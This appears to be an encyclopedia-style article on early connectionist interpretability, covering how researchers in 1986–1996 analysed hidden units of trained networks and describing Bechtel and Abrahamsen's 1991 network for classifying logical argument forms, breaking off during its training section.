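# Early Connectionist Interpretability: The Logic Networks of Bechtel and Abrahamsen and the Value Units of Dawson

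## Trained networks and the complaint that nobody could explain them

Connectionism is an approach to the study of the mind that models thinking with networks of simple processing units, loosely patterned on nerve cells, instead of programs that follow written rules. It became popular in cognitive science in the second half of the 1980s. Researchers trained these networks by example, so they could end up with a network that performed its task well without knowing how it did so. Early connectionist interpretability was the attempt to find out how such networks worked. One line of this research began with a small network for judging logical arguments, which the philosopher William Bechtel and the psychologist Adele Abrahamsen described in 1991. Michael Dawson, a psychologist at the University of Alberta, continued it in his laboratory, using an unusual kind of unit that turned out to be easier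 to interpret. Mechanistic interpretability, the present-day attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks, has much the same aim but studies far larger systems.

### How a network computes

A network consists of units and the connections between them. Each unit has a numerical activation, and each connection has a numerical weight. In a feedforward network, the units form layers and signals travel in only one direction. The modeller encodes a problem by setting the activations of the input units, and reads the answer from the activations of the output units. Any units between the input and output units are called hidden units.

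A unit's net input is the sum of the activations of the units that send to it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. An activation function then turns the net input into the unit's activation. Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, gives a small example. Input unit A is on (1) and input unit B is off (0). Hidden unit C receives A through a weight of 0.5 and B through a weight of 0.3, so its net input is (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.3) = 0.5. Hidden unit D, with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, gets 0.4. Green's hidden units pass these values on unchanged. The output unit E receives C through a weight of 1.5 and D through a weight of 0.8, so its net input is 0.75 + 0.32 = 1.07. E has a threshold of 1.0, so it turns on. With B on and A off, the net input would be 0.61 and E would stay off.

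Most networks of the period used a smoother rule than a threshold. A logistic unit computes its activation as

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−net input)),

which is 0.5 when the net input is zero, climbs towards 1 as the net input grows and sinks towards 0 as it becomes more negative. If E were a logistic unit, its activation would be 0.74 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. The smoothness matters for learning, because any small change in a weight now makes a small change in the output, and a training procedure can work out in which direction to push.

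Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986, is such a procedure. The modeller starts with small random weights, presents an input and compares the output with the correct one. If the correct answer in Green's first case is 1, a logistic E falls short by about 0.26. Backpropagation multiplies this shortfall by the slope of the logistic function at that point (0.19), which gives an error signal of about 0.049 for E. It then sends the signal backwards through the same weights, so C gets 1.5 times as much, about 0.073, and D gets 0.8 times as much, about 0.039. (If C and D were logistic too, their signals would also be multiplied by their own slopes.) Every weight changes by the error signal of the receiving unit times the activation of the sending unit, scaled by a learning rate. At a learning rate of 1, the weight from A to C rises from 0.5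 to 0.573, the weights from B do not change because B was off, and E's activation on the next try is 0.77. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, training typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds of such adjustments over all the examples.

The procedure doesn't specify what C and D should stand for. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky noted in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that hidden units are never "told" what their values should be, even during training. Training also doesn't have to give each hidden unit a clear role. In a localist network, one unit stands for one thing, such as a particular word. In a distributed representation, many units together represent each item, and each unit helps represent many items. A researcher who inspects one hidden unit of a distributed network may therefore find that it responds to inputs with nothing obvious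 in common.

### Symbols, subsymbols and a dilemma

Cognitive science already had a theory of thought when the networks arrived. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs, argued in 1976 that intelligence consists in operating on symbols. In their theory, symbols are physical patterns that stand for things and combine into larger expressions, which other processes create, modify and destroy. On this view, reasoning applies rules to expressions according to their structure. Green illustrates this with Newell and Simon's own program for logical deduction. To rewrite "if p then q" as "not p, or q", the program removes the conditional sign, inserts an "or" and puts a negation in front of p. Anyone reading the program can point to the place where this happens.

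Symbolic programs had known weaknesses by then. They tended to crash when information was missing, needed an elaborate framework before they could learn anything about a new domain, and coped badly with situations their programmers had not foreseen. Networks did better on all these counts. One that Green built in 1992 learned 80% of the standard transformations of propositional logic and then got the remaining 20% right without further training. But it had no part that removed a conditional sign. Green wrote that the activity of its hidden units "simply cannot be characterized in logical, or otherwise symbolic, terms", but the 2001 article includes no analysis of the hidden units to support this claim. István Berkeley and colleagues had already published an interpretation of the hidden units in a different logic network.

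Smolensky offered an explanation for why symbols might be hard to find. A network typically uses the activities of many units where a symbolic model uses one symbol, and Smolensky called each of these activities a subsymbol. Subsymbols correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use, and they take part only in arithmetic. A single step in a symbolic model, such as fetching an item from memory, may correspond to many small numerical operations in the network. On his account, the rules of symbolic theories approximately describe, at a coarse level, a system that is satisfying many soft numerical constraints at once.

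This position makes interpretation a necessity. To compare the two kinds of theory, Smolensky wrote, researchers must "amalgamate, so to speak, the subsymbols into symbols", which they cannot do without some idea of what the subsymbols represent. Smolensky also admitted that networks were "quite difficult to analyze" for high-level properties of the kind that matter here. (Berkeley later tried to settle what a subsymbol is by looking at the units of a trained network.)

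In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn (1988) argued that subsymbols were not new, since theories of speech sounds and of vision had used features finer than everyday concepts for years. Their main objection was about structure. Human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. A symbolic theory easily explains this, because the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement, and a mind that can assemble one can assemble the other. But a network could use one unit or pattern of activity for the first thought and an unrelated one for the second, so nothing would prevent it from having the first without the second.

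Connectionists thus faced a dilemma. If their networks had no structured representations, connectionists could not explain why thought is systematic. If the networks did have them, they were symbolic systems built from neuron-like parts, and the psychological theory was still the old one. Connectionists could hardly rule out the second possibility, since they agreed that a network can be wired to do whatever a conventional computer does.

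By 1994 researchers had put forward many models as evidence that a network could be systematic without implementing a symbolic system, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether they showed this. Chater and Oaksford objected to the word "merely" in the claim that a network "merely implements" a symbolic system. They argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn, in trying to account for the attractive properties of networks, had to give up their own assumption that psychology is independent of how the brain implements it. The reply has some force, but it doesn't settle whether a particular trained network contains symbols and rules. That depends on what the network's hidden units do, which no argument about networks in general can establish.

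### "A big pile of goo"

In a 1989 paper on removing unnecessary units from networks, Michael Mozer and Smolensky joked that networks resemble brains in that when you open them up, all you see is "a big pile of goo". The line became a standard quotation, appearing in Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* and in Dawson and Medler's *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning* (1996). Others were more pessimistic. In a 1992 article on neural networks and brain function, D. Robinson wrote, "We may have to accept the inexplicable nature of mature networks".

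As Berkeley reports it, the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that if nobody can interpret trained networks in detail, then such a network is neither a theory of human cognition nor a simulation of one, and does not even demonstrate a particular theoretical point. A working network seems at least to demonstrate that something is possible, but modellers want it to support the theoretical idea it embodies. Its success may be due to that idea, or to its number of hidden units, its encoding of the inputs or its learning rule. Until somebody finds out which, the success does not count in favour of the idea. McCloskey did not call for abandoning the method, and *Networks and Theories* (McCloskey, 1991) allowed that networks may still contribute to the development of theories.

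Mark Seidenberg, who had built a network with James McClelland for reading English words aloud, stated the worry bluntly in 1993. He wrote that for anyone who wants a simulation to clarify existing theoretical constructs, connectionism "looks like exactly the wrong way to go", because its models "do not clarify theoretical ideas, they obscure them".

An engineer can accept an opaque network, since one that sorts mail correctly is useful whether or not anyone understands it. But a cognitive scientist builds a model because nobody understands how people read or reason, and if the network behaves like people but is equally opaque, the scientist has to explain the network as well as the people. Green imagines a historian who trains a network on the political and economic conditions before many past uprisings, until it gives the correct outcome for every case. The hidden units correspond to nothing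 in history or political science, so the historian still has no theory of revolution.

The older theory of reading aloud held that people use two routes, looking up irregular words such as *yacht* in a mental dictionary and sounding out invented words such as *slint* by rule. Seidenberg and McClelland said that one route was enough, and in 1993 David Plaut and McClelland built a second network to support that claim. But Plaut and McClelland saw that backpropagation might have created two routes inside their network, with some hidden units storing the irregular words and the others handling general spelling patterns. They had to investigate their own model to learn which theory it supported. In *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, Coltheart distinguishes a model's network architecture from its functional architecture. The network architecture consists of the layers and connections,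 which the modeller designs and knows completely. Psychologists' questions are about the functional architecture, which is the organisation that training produces.

Plaut and McClelland found no hidden units reserved for irregular words. Coltheart, a defender of the two-route theory, replied that the network had 100 hidden units and about 700 irregular words to learn, so the result might have been different with a larger hidden layer. More fundamentally, Coltheart argued that a task usually has many solutions, that the random initial weights help decide which one backpropagation reaches, and that there is no reason to expect it to be the one people use. Coltheart therefore saw value only in networks that psychologists wire by hand to express a theory they already hold. Even a perfect interpretation of the network would not answer this objection, because knowing how a network reads does not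 establish that people read the same way. But researchers still need to interpret the network first, because they can hardly test a mechanism against human readers before they know what it is.

### Ways around the complaint

Few connectionists would commit themselves to the claim that a network is a model of the brain. If it were, it might need no psychological interpretation, since nobody expects a single neuron to stand for a belief. Smolensky left open what the neural counterpart of a unit might be. Paul Churchland was more sympathetic to treating networks as brain models, but he conceded that the connections leaving a real neuron seem to be all excitatory or all inhibitory, whereas a unit in a model has both kinds and training can turn one into the other.

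McCloskey suggested treating networks as biologists treat laboratory animals, as simpler systems on which researchers can perform experiments they could not perform on people. Green answered that findings from rats carry over to humans because the two share much of their physiology and evolutionary history, and that networks have no comparable connection to people. Green added that running a network is not really an experiment, because the outcome follows mathematically from the set-up. This second objection seems much weaker than the first, because nobody knows a trained network's organisation in advance, even though it follows strictly from the weights, and finding it takes work that looks much like experiment.

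Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, answered that critics were looking for the theory in the wrong place. Networks could implement existing theories, but Seidenberg also saw in connectionism a small set of general principles that apply across many domains. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, defended a similar view, arguing that theories are put forward by scientists rather than models, and that the terms of a connectionist theory describe whole networks rather than single units. The example was a study by Plaut and Tim Shallice of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which patients make errors of meaning as well as visual errors. They varied a network's layout, training and scoring, and after damage it still produced the same mixture of errors. In every version, each word meaning was a stable attractor, a pattern of activity into which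 the network settles from similar patterns.

That explains a network without labelling any individual unit. But Plaut and Shallice arrived at the explanation by examining the inside of their networks, so it meets McCloskey's condition and does not excuse others from meeting it. Most modellers did not do this work. Dawson (2018), in *Artificial Neural Networks and Music*, still called detailed analyses of a network's internal structure rare. Perez, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Artificial Neural Networks Classify Musical Triads?*, wrote that cognitive scientists often use networks without examining what is inside them.

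Researchers who did want to look inside trained networks did not agree on what an explanation should contain. Goldsmith was content with general properties that account for the behaviour of interest. Dawson and Medler wanted the algorithm, a detailed account of how a particular network gets from its inputs to its answers. Smolensky's programme needed a translation between the activities of units and the symbols of the older theories. A description could satisfy one of these demands and fail the others, so researchers had to decide what would count as explaining a network.

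## How hidden units were read in ordinary networks, 1986 to 1996

How researchers explained a network depended largely on its size. They could explain a network with twenty weights by reading the weights, but one with twenty thousand required statistics, which describe the hidden layer in much broader terms. Between 1986 and 1996, researchers tried both approaches on networks of logistic units, and some also tried to replace the network with a set of written rules.

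### Reading the weights

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that made backpropagation famous, fully explains a network trained to detect mirror symmetry. The network has six input units, each on or off, and its output unit should turn on when the right half of the pattern mirrors the left half. With only two hidden units, it learned all 64 patterns in 1,425 sweeps through the set.

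One hidden unit ended up with weights of 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2 from the six inputs, in order. Weights in mirror positions are equal and opposite, so a symmetrical pattern gives a sum of zero. The pattern 100001, for example, gives 14.2 − 14.2 = 0. The unit has a negative bias (a constant added to its net input), which keeps it off when the sum is zero. The pattern 100000 gives 14.2 and turns it on. The other hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so it turns on for patterns that give the first unit a negative sum. The output unit has a positive bias and stays on unless one of the hidden units turns it off.

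The sizes of the weights are close to the ratio 1:2:4, like the values of binary digits, so each of the eight possible left halves produces a different sum that only its own mirror image can cancel. If all the weights had been the same size, the asymmetrical pattern 100100 would also have cancelled.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams gave similar accounts of other small networks in their book chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. One network had to report whether an odd number of its four inputs were on. Its four hidden units learned to count, so that the number of hidden units that came on equalled the number of inputs that were off, whichever inputs those were. The researchers had not thought of this solution, or of the one for symmetry, before their networks produced them.

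In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of interpretability research, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) wrote that the *Nature* paper on backpropagation "arguably represents the first mechanistic interpretability study" because its authors inspected each activation and weight and compared the learned algorithm with human intuition about the task. That describes the paper's symmetry network well, but it is less accurate for the network that learned family relationships, because the authors labelled only some of its hidden units.

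Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, described the family network in more detail. It had to learn the relationships in two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", it had to turn on the output units for Colin's aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input gave no information about which people were alike. But the 24 input units for people connected to only six hidden units, which forced the network to represent people as patterns of activity across those six units. Another six hidden units encoded the relationship, and two more hidden layers, of 12 and 6 units, led to the output.

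Each input unit stands for one person, so the weights into a hidden unit show which people turn it on. Unit 1 separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the same place in the other family tree. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. None of the six units encoded sex. Hinton's explanation was that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always female. One of the six relationship units was used only to predict the sex of the answer.

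Hinton avoided the question of whether such a network really understands what "old" means. A researcher can specify the set of people for whom a unit is active, instead of saying that its activity means that a person is old. The features were useful in any case. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 relationships in the trees and tested it on the remaining four. It got all four right when it started from one set of random weights, and three when it started from another.

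To make the weights easier to read, Hinton also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change. A weight then stayed large only if training to reduce the error kept restoring it, so its final size showed how useful it was. But splitting a job between two units, each with weights half as large, gives a smaller sum of squared weights than using one unit, so the shrinking sometimes spread one feature over two nearly identical units.

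Hinton labelled units that encode people and relationships, but not the 12 units in the central layer, which combine the two. His labels for people depended on having one input unit per person. If each person had been a pattern over many input units, the weights would not have formed a list of names. He chose the labels by looking at a diagram and did not measure how well they fitted. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) describes the experiment again, but identifies the unit for the family branch as unit 4 instead of unit 6.

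### Clustering the activations

Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, noted that visual inspection had worked because most networks were simple, but becomes difficult or impossible with hundreds of hidden units. NETtalk was a larger network that turned English spelling into phonemes, the distinct sounds of speech. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, showed it seven letters at a time and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. The standard version had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 adjustable weights and thresholds. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech, it produced the right phoneme 95% of the time for those words and 78% of the time for another 439 words from the same child.

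Rosenberg analysed a version trained on a dictionary. He ran 1,000 new words through it and recorded the activations of the 80 hidden units each time it produced the correct phoneme. He averaged these activations for each of 48 phonemes, which gave a list of 80 numbers per phoneme, and computed the correlation between every pair of lists. A clustering procedure then repeatedly joined the two most similar phonemes or groups until all of them belonged to one tree.

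The main division in the tree was between vowels and consonants. The vowels divided first by whether the tongue is towards the front of the mouth or further back, and then by its height. The consonants were grouped more by spelling than by pronunciation. One group, for example, contained the sounds that the letter *t* usually stands for, including the two *th* sounds. Training gave this version of the network no information about tongue position, since each phoneme had its own output unit.

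Rosenberg later found that much of this organisation is already present in English spelling, because vowels with similar pronunciations tend to share letters. NETtalk may have learned only these simple correspondences, rather than how the mouth produces vowels. Clustering can reveal structure in a network's activations, but it cannot by itself show whether that structure was already in the data.

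Sejnowski and Rosenberg also compared networks that performed equally well but had started from different random weights. The networks differed completely in their weights and in the responses of their single units, but their clusters were similar. Clustering could therefore yield findings that held for more than one network, but it could not show what a particular hidden unit did, because networks whose units did different things had similar clusters.

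Paul Gorman and Sejnowski, in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets* (1988), came closer to interpreting single units. Their network distinguished the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a similarly shaped rock, using the energy in 60 frequency bands. The best networks classified 90.4% of 104 new echoes correctly, compared with 82.7% for a method that looks up the most similar known echo. To interpret a hidden unit, Gorman and Sejnowski multiplied each input by its weight to that unit for each echo, then clustered the resulting lists to see which kinds of echo drove the unit in the same way. With only a handful of hidden units and two possible answers, they could relate the units to properties of the sound such as its bandwidth, onset and decay.

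Clustering can also misrepresent what a network has learned. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria tested several methods on a descendant of NETtalk with 300 hidden units, which pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly. When he clustered words containing the letter *i*, the long and short vowels appeared to separate neatly. But *give* was in the group with the long vowel, next to *gibe*, and *pint* was with *tint*. Although the network had learned these exceptions, the tree placed them as if they followed the rule. Bullinaria argued that clustering relies on distances between activation patterns, which the network never computes. Its output units apply their own weights to the hidden units, and a small difference in the right direction can be enough to change the vowel.

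### Principal components

A layer of 70 hidden units has 70 activations at any moment, so each pattern of activity is a point in a 70-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. A researcher can then plot the points along two or three of these directions.

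Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991). His network received sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. It was recurrent, meaning that the activations of its 70 hidden units were fed back as extra input with the following word, so earlier words could affect later predictions. Each sentence therefore traced a path through the space of hidden activations. In a sentence such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the network has to keep the information that the main subject is plural through the clause about Mary. Elman found that the paths for singular and plural subjects differed along the second component until the main verb arrived. The first and eleventh components together showed how deeply one clause was embedded in another. Each level of embedding traced a similar path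 in a slightly shifted position.

The eleventh component accounts for less of the spread than ten others, so anyone who plotted only the first two or three would have missed it. The method ranks directions by how much activity varies along them, which is not the same as how much they affect the output.

Bullinaria had this problem with the reading network. The first component accounted for 9.6% of the variance, the second for 7.8% and the third for 6.7%, so even a three-dimensional plot would leave out about three quarters of the variance. Vowels, consonants and silent letters separated, but *give* was still in the wrong place. Shrinking the hidden layer to 30 units raised the three figures to only 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6%.

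Researchers could also look for a direction in the space of hidden unit activations that separates two groups chosen in advance, such as words with a long *i* and words with a short one. Bullinaria found that this could mislead. With 160 words and 300 hidden units, he got perfect separation even when he assigned the words to the two groups at random, because there were so many possible directions that one would always fit.

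The plot that worked best used directions the network had learned. Bullinaria multiplied the hidden activations by the weights to the output unit for a given phoneme, which gives that unit's net input. The two vowels separated cleanly, with *pint* and other awkward words on the correct side but close to the border. The method required an output unit for each phoneme, and Bullinaria acknowledged that it would be much harder with more complicated outputs. It also explains the hidden layer only by its effect on the output, and does not explain how the 300 units came to have those activations.

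### Measuring what one unit contributes

In a 1989 paper, Mozer and Smolensky proposed measuring the relevance of individual units. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They wanted to use the measure both to understand networks and to decide which units to delete.

Testing every unit this way means running the whole training set again for each one, so Mozer and Smolensky estimated the result instead. They imagined multiplying each unit's output by a number, where 1 leaves the unit unchanged and 0 removes it, and calculated how fast the error would start to rise as that number dropped from 1. A single backward pass, much like the one in backpropagation, gives this rate for all the units at once.

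Green's small network from the previous section illustrates the estimate. With a logistic output unit, E fell short of the correct answer by 0.255. Removing hidden unit C lowers E's net input to 0.32 and its activation to 0.579, which raises the error to 0.421. C's true relevance is therefore about 0.165. The estimate is the slope of the logistic function at E (0.19) times the signal that C sends (0.75), which is 0.143. For D, the true relevance is 0.065 and the estimate is 0.061. The estimates are a little low because the logistic curve gets steeper as the net input falls towards zero, but they rank the two units correctly.

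In one of Mozer and Smolensky's test problems, the output should be on when inputs A and B are both on, and also in one exceptional case, when all four inputs are off. A network can solve this with one hidden unit for the rule and another for the exception. Without the first unit, the network gets four of the sixteen answers wrong, and without the second it gets one wrong, so the unit for the rule ranks as more relevant. But a researcher still has to check which inputs turn each unit on to learn that one handles a rule and the other an exception.

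Dennis Sanger's contribution analysis, also from 1989, is more detailed than relevance because it gives a separate number for every input pattern and every output unit. As Bullinaria presents it, a hidden unit's contribution to an output unit is the hidden unit's activation times the weight between them, with a positive sign if it pushes the output towards the answer the network gives. In Green's example, the contributions of C and D are the two signals that add up to E's net input. The analysis soon produces too many numbers to read easily, so Sanger applied principal component analysis to the contributions of a simplified reading network.

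Both measures have trouble with networks that spread a computation over many units. Bullinaria and Nick Chater counted how many input patterns depended on at least one contribution so large that removing it would reverse the answer. All of the patterns did in the smallest networks that could do the task, but none did in networks with more than about 150 hidden units. A researcher who removed units one at a time from such a large network would see no answers change and might conclude that no unit mattered, although the units together produce the answers.

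Mueller and colleagues wrote that interest in causal methods based on interventions had not yet been established in this period. That seems right as a description of the field, but relevance is an exception in spirit, since its definition rests on the effect of removing a unit. (Ablation and activation patching now test explanations by similar means.)

### Turning a network into rules

Other researchers replaced the opaque network with rules that people could read. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), by Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, describes a method that produces one rule for each hidden and output unit. Each rule has the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true, then the unit is on".

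Suppose a hidden unit has a bias of −6 and five inputs, each on or off, with these weights:

| Input | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The method first groups similar weights and replaces them with their average, so A, B and C all get 4.0, while D and E get 0.05. It then drops D and E, because they are too weak to affect whether the unit turns on. In a real network, a further round of training adjusts the biases to correct any errors this causes. The simplified unit turns on when 4.0 times the number of active inputs among A, B and C exceeds 6. One active input gives 4 and two give 8, so the rule is "at least 2 of A, B and C". This rule matches the original unit's behavior for all 32 possible combinations of inputs.

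The rule "at least 2 of A, B and C" replaces three ordinary if-then rules: one for A and B, one for A and C, and one for B and C. A rule of the form "at least 5 of 10" replaces 252. Towell and Shavlik extracted such rules from networks trained on problems in genetics, including a set of 106 DNA sequences in which the network had to recognise promoters, the places where the copying of a gene begins. The rules were nearly as accurate as the networks. But Towell and Shavlik had built the networks from biologists' existing rules before training, so many hidden units already had a name and a purpose.

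Mark Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN (1996) builds a decision tree that imitates a trained network, without examining the hidden units. It gives the network inputs, including new ones it generates, and fits the tree to the outputs. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, and TREPAN's questions can take the M-of-N form. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the share of test cases on which the tree and the network gave the same output. It ranged from about 86% to 96% across four problems, which included heart disease and the votes of members of Congress.

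TREPAN's trees and Towell and Shavlik's rules explain different things, even when both are accurate. Rumelhart and colleagues' chapter on internal representations illustrates the difference with the exclusive-or problem, which asks for an output when exactly one of two inputs is on. In a network they designed as an illustration, the hidden unit turns on when both inputs are on and cancels their effect on the output. In a network that learned the task by backpropagation, the hidden unit turns on when neither input is on, and direct connections from the inputs switch the output off when both are on. "Exactly one input is on" predicts the answers of both networks perfectly, but it cannot describe their internal steps, because those differ.

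A psychologist cannot use a TREPAN tree to tell whether a network reasons by applying rules, because TREPAN would produce a tree for any classifier.

In a 1992 paper on recurrent networks, C. Lee Giles and colleagues extracted rules that keep track of internal states. Their networks read strings of 0s and 1s and learned to accept some and reject others, such as any string with three 0s in a row. The researchers divided the range of each hidden unit into a few equal intervals, which cut the space of activations into boxes. They then fed in strings, recorded which box the network moved to after each digit, and merged equivalent boxes. The result was a finite-state machine, a diagram of states and the moves between them. Four states are enough for the example: the string so far does not end in 0, ends in one 0, ends in two 0s, or has already been rejected.

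This is much closer to a description of the network's own steps, because the states come from its hidden activations. It is still an idealisation. Giles and colleagues reported that some of the extracted machines classified new strings better than the networks they came from, so those machines must differ from their networks. This is presumably because a network's activations drift over a long string while the machine's states stay fixed. The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of hidden units. With three intervals per unit, four units give 81 boxes and ten give 59,049, although a trained network visits only some of them.

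In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) liken this work to recent attempts to extract mechanisms from large language models. According to Mueller and colleagues, the older methods failed on larger networks because those networks encoded more rules, and beyond a certain point the extracted rules or trees were no easier to understand than the network.

### What a single level of activity means

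Besides size, another difficulty was that rules left out differences in activation. The hidden unit with the rule "at least 2 of A, B and C" has an activation of about 0.88 when two of these inputs are on and about 0.998 when all three are. Both count as "on" under the rule. If the next unit receives this one through a weight of 10, the difference changes that unit's net input by more than 1, which may well affect the answer.

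Rumelhart and colleagues already knew that intermediate activation levels can carry information. In one demonstration in their chapter, the signals from two input units had to pass through a single hidden unit, which therefore had to distinguish all four combinations of inputs. It settled at activations of about 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, one for each combination. Hinton's unit for generation similarly used three levels. But the researchers could examine these units by eye, and Rumelhart and colleagues had designed the bottleneck in their demonstration themselves.

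No comparable routine existed for a larger network. Rosenberg averaged each hidden unit's activation over all occurrences of a phoneme, which hid any differences between words. A principal component is a weighted combination of every unit in the layer, so a researcher can know what it encodes and still be unable to explain why one unit has an activation of 0.6 for some inputs and 0.9 for others. To explain that, the researcher has to take one hidden unit at a time, record its activation for every input, and look for what the inputs at each level have in common. Berkeley and colleagues made this procedure the basis of band analysis in 1995, for a network whose units suited it far better than logistic units do.

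## Bechtel and Abrahamsen's network for judging arguments, 1991

Bechtel and Abrahamsen's 1991 textbook, *Connectionism and the Mind*, describes a network that receives a short logical argument and has to classify its form and validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Berkeley and colleagues took the problems for their 1995 network from this book. Symbolic theories were strongest in logic, and the first working artificial intelligence program, Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, was a logic program. Bechtel and Abrahamsen argued that if networks could succeed at logic, there was reason for optimism about the rest of higher-level thinking.

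### What logic students learn

The idea came from Bechtel's teaching, which Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) describe in *Pattern Recognition and Cognition*, a chapter of the book's second edition. Students had to distinguish valid forms such as modus ponens ("if p, then q; p; therefore q") from invalid ones such as affirming the consequent ("if p, then q; q; therefore p"). On the symbolic view, a mind that runs on if-then rules already uses modus ponens whenever it applies one, so a logic course only has to make the student aware of it. But error rates of 25% were not unusual, even on fairly simple tests.

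Bechtel let students correct their homework in class before handing it in. Many did not notice their errors even when they heard the right answer, and some changed right answers to wrong ones, typically because they confused modus ponens with affirming the consequent. A computer program helped more. It rejected wrong answers immediately and kept setting problems until the student got, for example, 14 of the last 15 right. Many struggling students copied out a template of each argument form and compared it with the problem. Over time they made fewer errors and relied less on the templates.

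Bechtel and Abrahamsen concluded that the students were learning to recognise patterns, but allowed that rules might explain the same observations. A student might begin with one overly general rule that covers both modus ponens and affirming the consequent, and split it later, or might hold several competing rules and sometimes apply the wrong one. The templates fit this rule-based account quite well, since a student who checks an argument against a written template is following an explicit procedure. The observations are clearer evidence against the idea that a logic course merely names rules the mind already has.

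Bechtel and Abrahamsen built a network that they thought might be able to do the task. They did not try to simulate the students, because they had no worked-out theory of which information the students used.

### Twelve forms and 576 problems

The problems use twelve argument forms, six valid and six invalid:

| Name | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If p, then q; p; therefore q | If p, then q; q; therefore p |
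| Modus tollens | If p, then q; not q; therefore not p | If p, then q; not p; therefore not q |
| Alternative syllogism | p or q; not p; therefore q | p or q; p; therefore not q |
| Alternative syllogism | p or q; not q; therefore p | p or q; q; therefore not p |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Not both p and q; p; therefore not q | Not both p and q; not p; therefore q |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Not both p and q; q; therefore not p | Not both p and q; not q; therefore p |

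The invalid alternative syllogisms fail because "or" here allows both parts to be true. Bechtel and Abrahamsen treated affirming the consequent as the invalid version of modus ponens, a choice they called somewhat arbitrary.

To turn a form into a problem, they replaced p and q with two different letters from A, B, C and D, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 possible pairs. Each letter could also be negated or not, which gives four combinations. The 12 forms therefore produced 12 × 12 × 4 = 576 problems.

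The network had 14 input units. Each letter took two units (A is 01, B is 10, C is 11 and D is 00), with a third unit in front of it that was 1 if the letter was negated. The connective took two more: 11 for "if, then", 01 for "or" and 10 for "not both". The argument "If A, then not C; not C; therefore A" becomes:

| | A | if, then | not C | not C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input units | 0 01 | 11 | 1 11 | 1 11 | 0 01 |

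The first eight input units encoded the first premise, the next three the second premise, and the last three the conclusion. Two of the three output units gave the argument's form (01 for modus ponens, 10 for modus tollens, 11 for alternative syllogism and 00 for disjunctive syllogism), and the third was 1 for a valid argument and 0 for an invalid one. The example affirms the consequent, so the correct output is 01 for modus ponens, followed by 0 for invalid.

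The network had two layers of ten logistic units each between its inputs and outputs. Bechtel and Abrahamsen chose these numbers by trial and error. Every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, which makes 140 + 100 + 30 = 270 weights. That is far fewer than NETtalk had, but too many to interpret by inspection, the way Rumelhart and colleagues did with their symmetry network. The letters also had no input units of their own, unlike the people in Hinton's family tree network, so a large weight from one input unit has no obvious meaning.

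### What the problems require

A network has to compare different parts of the input to solve these problems. For example, the second premise of modus tollens does not always contain a negation. If q is "not C", then "not q" is C, and the problem reads "If A, then not C; C; therefore not A". The network has to work out which letter of the first premise the second premise repeats, and whether its sign (negated or not) has changed.

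The effect of a sign change depends on the connective. With "or", the argument is valid if the sign changes, and with "not both" it is valid if the sign stays the same. With "if, then", an unchanged sign marks the argument as modus ponens and a changed sign marks it as modus tollens. An "if, then" argument is valid if the second premise repeats the first letter with the same sign or the second letter with the opposite sign. The task resembles a larger version of the exclusive-or problem, in which neither input alone determines the output.

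But the network never has to compare the conclusion with the premises. Each first premise can be followed by only four second premises, since the second repeats one of two letters with the same or the opposite sign. Each of these pairs always comes with the same conclusion. For example, "If A, then B" and "A" are always followed by "B". A network could therefore give all 576 correct answers without using the three conclusion units, although judging validity in general requires looking at the conclusion. Berkeley later attributed a gap in another network's version of modus ponens to the restricted range of these problems.

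### Training and results

Bechtel and Abrahamsen divided the problems into three sets of 192. Each set contained valid and invalid examples of every basic type, such as a modus ponens argument with A or not-A in the first position and B or not-B in the second. As a result, many test problems probably differed from a training problem only in their negations.

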